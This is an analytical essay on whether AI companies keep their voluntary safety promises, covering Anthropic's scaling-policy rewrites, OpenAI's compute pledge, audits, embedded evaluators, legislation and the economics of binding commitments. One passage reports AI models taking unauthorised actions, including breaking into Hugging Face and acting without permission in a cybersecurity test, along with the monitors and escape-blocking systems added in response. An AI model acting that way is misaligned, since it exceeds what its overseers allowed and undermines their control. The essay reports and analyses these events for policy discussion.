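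Both changes had a plausible rationale. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. By March it had also added thresholds above those for ASL-3, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, so it had done part of the work the dropped promise required. Still, that promise was easy to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it about seven weeks before anyone could have checked, in May, whether it had been kept.

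### The 2026 rewrite

In the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which it says it cannot commit to adopting alone.

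Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own promises on automated AI research. It recommends that every developer at that threshold make a strong argument that neither the most capable states nor the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of critical AI development, and systematically test its models' alignment. It could keep all these promises and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

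Anthropic defended the split between its own commitments and its recommendations for the industry partly by citing a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise that standard. But the recommendations mostly ask for security roughly in line with the next standard down, so the report does less to explain why Anthropic would not promise to meet them itself.

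Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. In 2023 the company promised to pause except in an emergency, but it now promises to delay only if it has favourable evidence about its rivals.

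Anthropic has revised the new policy four times. Anthropic's own log of changes shows that some revisions tightened the policy and others loosened it.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it; clarifies that "double" refers to progress in AI, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the separate trust that helps govern the company request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
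| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the automated research threshold; requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from public reports; guarantees the complete reports to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with ordinary clearance |

Version 3.0's weapons threshold covered models that significantly helped a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The threshold in place since May is broader because it includes weapons comparable to COVID-19, but narrower because the model must be able to replace a leading specialist. A model that considerably helped an expert team but couldn't replace a leading specialist might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

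In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised that separate internal reviewers would criticise each Risk Report. By version 3.4, it promised only to ask for internal feedback. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

No public evidence shows that the condition for a pause had arisen by February 2026. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the first of its two thresholds for automated research, though it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks from misaligned models, and Anthropic published such a report anyway.

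Anthropic also followed its own procedure. Before it reached the higher levels, it publicly announced that it was restructuring the commitments. On this view, it withdrew a conditional promise before the condition was met, as the text had always allowed.

Critics reply that people want a promise to stop because stopping will be expensive. An insurer that cancels a policy as a flood approaches fails its customer even if it gives proper notice. The complaint is stronger because Anthropic had also rewritten requirements in spring 2025, shortly before they applied.

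People outside the company also disagree with it about what they were told. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, but these were private conversations that others cannot check. Some of the public record supports his account, however. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published an essay, *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. He was speaking for himself, but readers could reasonably conclude from the essay that the policy was a commitment to pause. The essay does not show that anyone made a decision because of it, and Karnofsky says he has rarely seen evidence of that kind.

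Anthropic had faced a similar complaint after it released Claude 3 in March 2024. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a conversation with Amodei in late 2022 that had given him the impression that the company would release only its second-best models, to avoid speeding up the race. The published policy contained no such promise. An employee can sincerely describe what the company intends without being able to commit the company to it, so such assurances deserve less weight than the written policy.

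It is probably most accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The company did not violate the policy's text, but it had called the policy a public commitment and is responsible for the expectations this created. Anyone who had counted on the company to stop lost as much as if it had broken the promise.

### OpenAI's computing power and its clause on competitors

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that month that the team never received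 anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

OpenAI apparently has not kept the promise, though outsiders cannot prove this without figures that the company has not published. The team that was supposed to get the computing power lasted less than a year, and the only detailed account comes from people who say the team did not get it. However, the four years do not end until July 2027, and OpenAI could also argue that other teams work on alignment.

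The promise would have been hard to check in any case, because OpenAI did not explain how it would count the 20% or which projects would qualify. The promised amount would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's computing power. If that power tripled every year, a fifth of what the company had in July 2023 would have been less than 1% of its total three years later. Keeping the promise was therefore difficult mainly at the beginning, when product teams wanted the same chips and the Superalignment team reportedly went without them.

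OpenAI has also changed its safety framework. In the first version, published in December 2023, it said it would not release a model that was still "high" risk after safeguards, or continue developing one that was still "critical". In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

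This clause is narrower than Anthropic's of October 2024, because the rival must have released a system, not just be close to building one. OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, and it has announced none. But OpenAI itself would judge whether each condition was met.

### The Seoul deadline and late safety reports

The Seoul commitments gave companies until the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Sixteen companies made the commitments at first, and four more joined later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, including most of the leading American developers. Some met the deadline by only a few days, and others, such as France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, missed it. A rate of 60% is not impressive, because publishing a framework takes little effort compared with what the companies had promised to do once they had one.

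Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time, but it applied only to unspecified future models. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months, but released it in August 2025, about three months late. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. xAI published a model card, a short document describing a model and its tests, about six weeks after the release.

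Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card three weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The wording of the commitments does not settle whether Google broke them. Companies agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but the text sets no deadline for reports on individual models. They also agreed to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risk "if at all", so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

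Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, again with no deadline. It did publish one, so it's fair to say Google kept the promise late. The delay mattered because people could use the model for three weeks before they could read what Google had found.

### What the audits measured

Individual cases tend to be the ones that somebody complained about. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani were more systematic in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Sixteen companies had agreed to eight commitments, on subjects such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. Wang and her colleagues used a detailed rubric to score each company on public evidence that it had kept its commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

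The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. If all eight commitments counted equally, leaving this one out would raise the overall average only to about 58%, so poor disclosure about security does not explain most of the shortfall.

A company that scored zero had published no qualifying evidence, but it may still have had security. Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since a detailed description of their defences would help attackers. But they could have hired an auditor to confirm that the defences existed without publishing how they worked. Wang and her colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a way that others can verify.

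In December 2025 Lily Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

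Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. This may be the audit's most useful result here, because a company that never says when it will stop can't break a promise to stop, and a study of broken promises would leave it out.

Stelling and her colleagues graded what companies said they would do, while Wang and her colleagues graded what companies had visibly done. A company could get a high score from SaferAI and then ignore or rewrite its framework. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework, and less than three months later it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, but these did not include its pledge of computing power, so its apparent failure to keep that pledge did not affect its score.

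Public documents also cannot show how a company behaved when safety conflicted with a product launch. That evidence usually comes from employees or leaked records, as it did for OpenAI's pledge. A company that admits its failures may look worse than one that hides them, and most of what outsiders know about the lapses in Anthropic's first year comes from Anthropic.

### Promises that companies kept

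The ASL-3 safeguards are the best example of an AI company keeping a conditional promise. Anthropic described them in September 2023, when it had no model that needed them, and put them in place 20 months later, on the day it released Opus 4, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Anthropic says it has been improving them ever since. A week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. That makes the achievement smaller, but the change did not affect the filters, which were the more important protection against biological and chemical misuse.

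OpenAI did something similar in July 2025. It applied its safeguards for "high" biological risk to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In both cases the company could keep its promise and still launch the product.

Anthropic has also kept several smaller promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the first one, on Opus 4.6, in February 2026. In August it published a Risk Report, as its new policy required, about six months after the first. The policy did not yet require an outside review, but Anthropic agreed to one, and METR had the right to say when the company had removed information from it and whether this affected the findings.

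Anthropic has also met some of its public safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting such weaknesses. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by the target date of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. It also deliberately sets goals it thinks it can reach, so a high success rate partly reflects how it chooses them.

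In September 2026 Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which that month's White House accord encouraged. By the end of November, Amodei had written that the company had begun working with them.

Companies also held back models in 2026 without having promised to. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it did not require the company to withhold the model.

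*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model continued to believe it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

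The companies used the pauses in training to add safeguards. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Many people had doubted that companies in a race would accept real pauses in training. But these pauses followed incidents, and each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

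Anthropic's six-week delay in November came closer to that, because no incident prompted it and the company said it would extend the delay if its safety work was not satisfactory by January. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that this was the company's first major public decision about a model since its shares began trading earlier that month. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

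Investors evidently did not punish a short delay, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and shareholders might react very differently to a year-long pause. The delay also came amid heavy criticism. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Public pressure may therefore have contributed to the delay, a role people once expected the written pledge to play.

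### Do companies keep cheap promises more often?

If companies respond to incentives, they are likely to keep promises that are easy to fulfil, due soon and easy to check more often than demanding promises about the distant future. The cases above mostly fit this pattern.

| Promise | Cost and timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test models at least every three months | Cheap, near-term | Kept, once three days late; later relaxed |
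| Anthropic: report on sabotage risk for models beyond Opus 4.5 | Cheap, near-term | Kept |
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Cheap, near-term | Kept so far |
| Anthropic: match its bug bounties by January 2027 | Fairly cheap, under a year | Kept early |
| Google: report on significant new models | Cheap, near-term | Kept late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| xAI: revise its framework within three months | Cheap, near-term | Kept about three months late |
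| Anthropic: define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Fairly cheap, no fixed date | Dropped |
| Anthropic: apply ASL-3 safeguards when needed | Moderate cost, no fixed date | Kept, after narrowing the security standard |
| OpenAI: give alignment research 20% of its 2023 computing power | Costly, four years | Apparently not kept |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Very costly, no fixed date | Dropped before any test |

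Companies kept six of the seven less burdensome promises, counting those kept late, and neither of the two burdensome ones. This count leaves out the ASL-3 safeguards, which fall in between. If burden made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Counting the ASL-3 safeguards as a burdensome promise raises that figure to about 18%. Since reclassifying one case more than doubles the figure, the sample is too small to establish that companies are less likely to keep burdensome promises.

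The sample isn't random either. It contains promises that companies reported keeping and promises that critics noticed them breaking. For half of the six less demanding promises that companies kept or kept late, part of the evidence is only the company's own word. The less demanding promises also tend to be near-term and easy to check, so these cases can't show which of the three features matters. The dropped ASL-4 tests suggest that being undemanding is not enough for a promise to be kept. The Seoul deadline suggests the same, because eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by the end of 2025, although doing so required little of them and was easy to check.

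There is the least evidence on whether companies have kept the promises that matter most for a plan to stop at a threshold. OpenAI has not said whether its research system reached "critical", so it is unclear whether the two-week pause was meant to keep the company's promise to halt development or was a separate decision.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay has come closer to being tested. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November the company told investors it had met its automated research threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. In documentation dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The promise could still apply, because it covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop".

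But it also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The alternative condition requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it is safe. Anthropic has therefore not promised to stop at its own threshold as long as the race stays close and at least one company in it cannot show that its model is safe.

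## What would make a promise to stop binding?

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice, and have done worst at keeping those that required the most. Economists can explain this without assuming bad faith. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a plan can be the best option when someone announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between. They called this time inconsistency.

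One of their examples was building on a flood plain. Suppose, for illustration, that houses there are worth 20 to their owners, flood defences cost 30, and a flood would do 100 of damage to undefended houses. The government should announce that it will never build defences, so that nobody builds houses. But once the houses are there, it will spend 30 to prevent 100 of damage. Builders foresee this and ignore the announcement. Society ends up 10 worse off than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

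A promise to pause AI development has the same structure. The company gets the benefits early, because the promise reassures staff, attracts recruits and may make legislators less eager to regulate. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company already has those benefits, and pausing would only hurt it. Rivals can foresee this, so the promise gives them little reason to slow down.

A company that drops a promise will usually say that it has learned something. Karnofsky defended Anthropic's rewrite this way. Changing a plan because the facts have changed is not time inconsistency, but a company that merely finds its promise burdensome can also point to new facts, and outsiders will struggle to tell the two cases apart.

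Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes how people can make threats and promises believable by giving up the freedom to act differently later. An army that threatens to stand and fight is more believable if it has burned the bridge behind it. Schelling also gave the example of a company's legal "right" to be sued, which helps it borrow because few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court. An AI company that can rewrite its own safety framework has given up very little freedom.

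### The price of breaking a promise

A company that cares only about its own interests will keep a promise if

p × L > G

where p is the probability that someone enforces it, L is the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking it. Enforcement requires someone to see the breach and someone to act on it. If the chance of the first is 60%, and the chance of the second is then 50%, p is only 30%.

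California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. Suppose a company could save $500,000 in staff time by skipping a promised assessment, but would have an 80% chance of paying the full fine. The expected penalty is $800,000, so it does the assessment. But if it could gain $20 billion by breaking a promise to pause, the maximum fine for one violation would be 20,000 times too small, even if punishment were certain.

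The European Union can fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. With a 50% chance of enforcement, that fine would deter breaches worth up to $750 million. At the same odds, deterring a breach worth $20 billion would take a fine of more than $40 billion.

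The company may have a third option, which is to rewrite the promise. If the resulting criticism and lost trust amount to a loss of K, the company will keep the promise only if G is smaller than both p × L and K. Raising the fine to $100 billion would achieve nothing if the company could lawfully change its framework and face only a week of bad press.

| Device | Who can change the rule | Who can see a breach | Who can act on it |
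|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The company | Staff, and outsiders if the company or a leak informs them | Recruits, customers and investors |
| Anthropic's corporate structure | The board | Directors and trustees, if managers inform them | The trust, by choosing directors |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The evaluators, within the access they have | Nobody directly, though evaluators can publish |
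| California's law | The company, for its framework; legislators, for the law | State officials and whistleblowers | The attorney general |
| The EU's AI Act | The company, for its framework; EU legislators, for the underlying duties | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission |
| Licensing | Legislators or the licensing agency | The agency, through its tests | The agency, by refusing approval |

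### Reputation and the White House accord

Amodei writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Recruits could also punish a broken promise by turning a company down and telling it why, but only if they knew the promise had been broken.

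The punishment may also be too small to deter a company from breaking its promise. If a company gained $20 billion by not pausing, but lost a reputation for keeping promises worth $2 billion a year for five years, it would still be $10 billion better off. Reputation matters even less to a company that expects the first developer of very powerful AI to dominate the industry.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies heavily on reputation. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

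The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

None of these layers sets a danger threshold or requires a company to stop. The outside evaluator is to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as the company intended.

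Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A White House task force has since given the accord a deadline, telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A promise to a president probably carries more weight than a promise to the public, because his administration controls export rules and government contracts. But a president can lose interest in the accord at any time, and nobody else can enforce it.

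### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's corporate structure gives public shareholders almost no control. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders own a holding company, through which they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose that control if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

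This structure makes it easier for Anthropic to keep a promise to pause, because shareholders who wanted faster growth could not vote the leadership out. It does not make the leadership pause, since in Schelling's terms it binds only the investors, not the founders. The trust could choose directors who took a threshold more seriously, but the company dropped its pledge in February 2026 even though the trust already existed.

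### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access, can notice dangers that arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A misaligned model used inside a company could also try to corrupt its successor long before release.

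Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun receiving this kind of access. Six of them worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

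Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, but METR published its view that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the automated research threshold. The review may have hastened Anthropic's admission to investors less than a week later, but the company's stock market listing gave it another reason to be frank.

Nothing required Anthropic to act on what METR found. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their conclusions. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's November findings are some evidence that it will contradict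 Anthropic in public, but they do not answer the objection about authority. Apollo Research, which does this kind of work itself, similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

Outsiders also have to take much of the evaluators' work on trust. In November a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the complete version of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined on 4 December and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied that day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by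 11 December (Byrne, 2026, in a letter under the same title).

A company can also refuse access altogether. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

OpenAI's version of embedding is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. On 12 September he pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the White House accord, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. METR's first assessment, for example, covers only one large training run.

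Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The public would then know that something was missing, but might not know how serious it was.

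### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

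Outsiders lack the evidence to decide between these accounts. A company needs to control who receives its secrets, including secrets that attackers could use. But even if OpenAI was right about the rules, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward, which would make breaches harder to detect.

California's frontier AI law offers limited help. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but its list of recipients does not include outside evaluators.

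### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

Google reported in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do about it. They pointed out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety.

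California's law makes a developer's promise to stop only partly binding. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance. This makes secretly breaking its own rules riskier. But the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that no longer wants to stop at a threshold can lawfully raise the threshold before its model reaches it.

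A company can also keep its more demanding promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it dropped the pledge to pause, and the Californian law, though already in force, did not prevent this. Such a law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less.

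The European law gives companies less discretion. They can rewrite their frameworks, but the AI Act itself requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it. But the Act does not say how much systemic risk is too much, so the Commission would have to establish that a model was too risky while the company was eager to launch it. The Commission also has little power over a model that a company uses only inside the United States.

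In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the US Senate for binding standards set by the government. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

### The models withdrawn in June

The US government had already shown that it could take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that June had called for a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to top models. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement, but an analysis in Lawfare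 described the result as a licensing system in practice.

The June withdrawal order against Anthropic was the most effective enforcement of 2026, and it did not depend on a fine. A fine makes selling a dangerous model more expensive, but a withdrawal order takes away most of the revenue from selling it. A company could still gain by using the model internally, and the order did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

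But the government was not enforcing a promise, because it had not published a threshold in advance. Anthropic could not have known which safeguards would keep its models available, and other companies could not learn from the case how to prepare. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. A government with unpublished criteria can also use them to punish a company it dislikes or spare one it favours. The threat of withdrawal therefore frightens companies without giving them a clear reason to build any particular safeguard.

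### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a change from the original FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in July and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

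The table compares the three bills with a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October.

| Proposal | Power to block a model | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The government can block a dangerous model | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Creates a full licensing system |
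| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The government can block a dangerous model | Puts government evaluators inside companies, allows limits on how fast capabilities grow, and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Anthropic's October draft | The government must show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Requires no licence for evaluators and overrides some state laws |

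The MONITOR Act and a power to block differ mainly when the evidence is uncertain. The Act keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, while a power to block lets the company release the model unless the regulator acts. In the earlier example of an imperfect biology test, a flagged model had a 31% chance of being dangerous. A licensing agency could withhold approval on that evidence, but the government would probably fail to persuade a court that catastrophe was imminent. As long as test results are inconclusive, Anthropic's October standard would rarely stop a model.

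Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay endorsed government power to block a model whose risk to the public was unacceptable, a much lower bar than imminent catastrophe. Anthropic has not explained how far the essay replaces the draft, and legislators can reasonably ask which it will lobby for.

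A licensing agency can face the same temptation as a company. Its officials may sincerely intend to refuse dangerous models, then be asked to approve one that could bring economic growth, military advantage or a lead over China. The MONITOR Act makes it somewhat harder for them to give in because they would have to sign an approval, whereas officials who only had the power to block a model could give in by doing nothing. Fixed criteria and published reasons would make it harder still.

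The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would cover harms that the regulator failed to prevent, but no company can pay more than it owns. Liability would give a company with $500 billion no reason to consider three-quarters of the damage from a $2 trillion disaster. Mowshowitz, who supports keeping liability, agrees in his reply to Amodei that liability alone is not enough.

None of the bills is law, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January will have to start again in the next. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If the time horizons of AI models kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that period.

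### The cost of binding too tightly

A binding rule also prevents people from correcting a mistake. Suppose a pause costs $20 billion and prevents $40 billion of harm if the model is dangerous, and without a binding rule the company would fail to pause for a dangerous model 80% of the time. The rule then gains an average of $16 billion when the model is dangerous and wastes $20 billion when it is not. The rule is worth having only if at least 56% of the models that trigger it are dangerous. For a rule that requires a $50 million filter and prevents $1 billion of harm, the same calculation gives about 6%.

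Because today's tests are poor, a legislature has a much stronger case for requiring companies to use filters, keep records and give evaluators access than for requiring one company to halt automatically after a single ambiguous result.

The political economist Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that a government can benefit from appointing a central banker who is strict about inflation, while keeping the power to overrule the banker at a penalty to itself. The penalty means the government overrules the banker only in a serious emergency. AI companies' escape clauses resemble this arrangement, except that the company using the clause also judges whether there is an emergency and faces little penalty for being wrong. A clause that required a regulator's consent or a large payment would be harder to abuse.

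Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having new ones take effect only after two years. Two years is a very long time in AI, but the delay could be shorter and apply only when a company weakens its framework, so the company could still tighten its rules immediately. A six-month delay would have kept Anthropic's pledge to pause in force until 24 August 2026, through the summer in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

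## Can rival companies and states stop at the same time?

Congress could make every American company stop at a threshold, but it has no power over companies in China. For both countries to stop together, each must either prefer a joint halt to racing alone or face a penalty for continuing. Game theorists model these two cases as different games.

### When each side would stop if the other did

In the tables below, A and B are two companies or two countries. Each cell gives A's result, then B's, and higher numbers are better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does:

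| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

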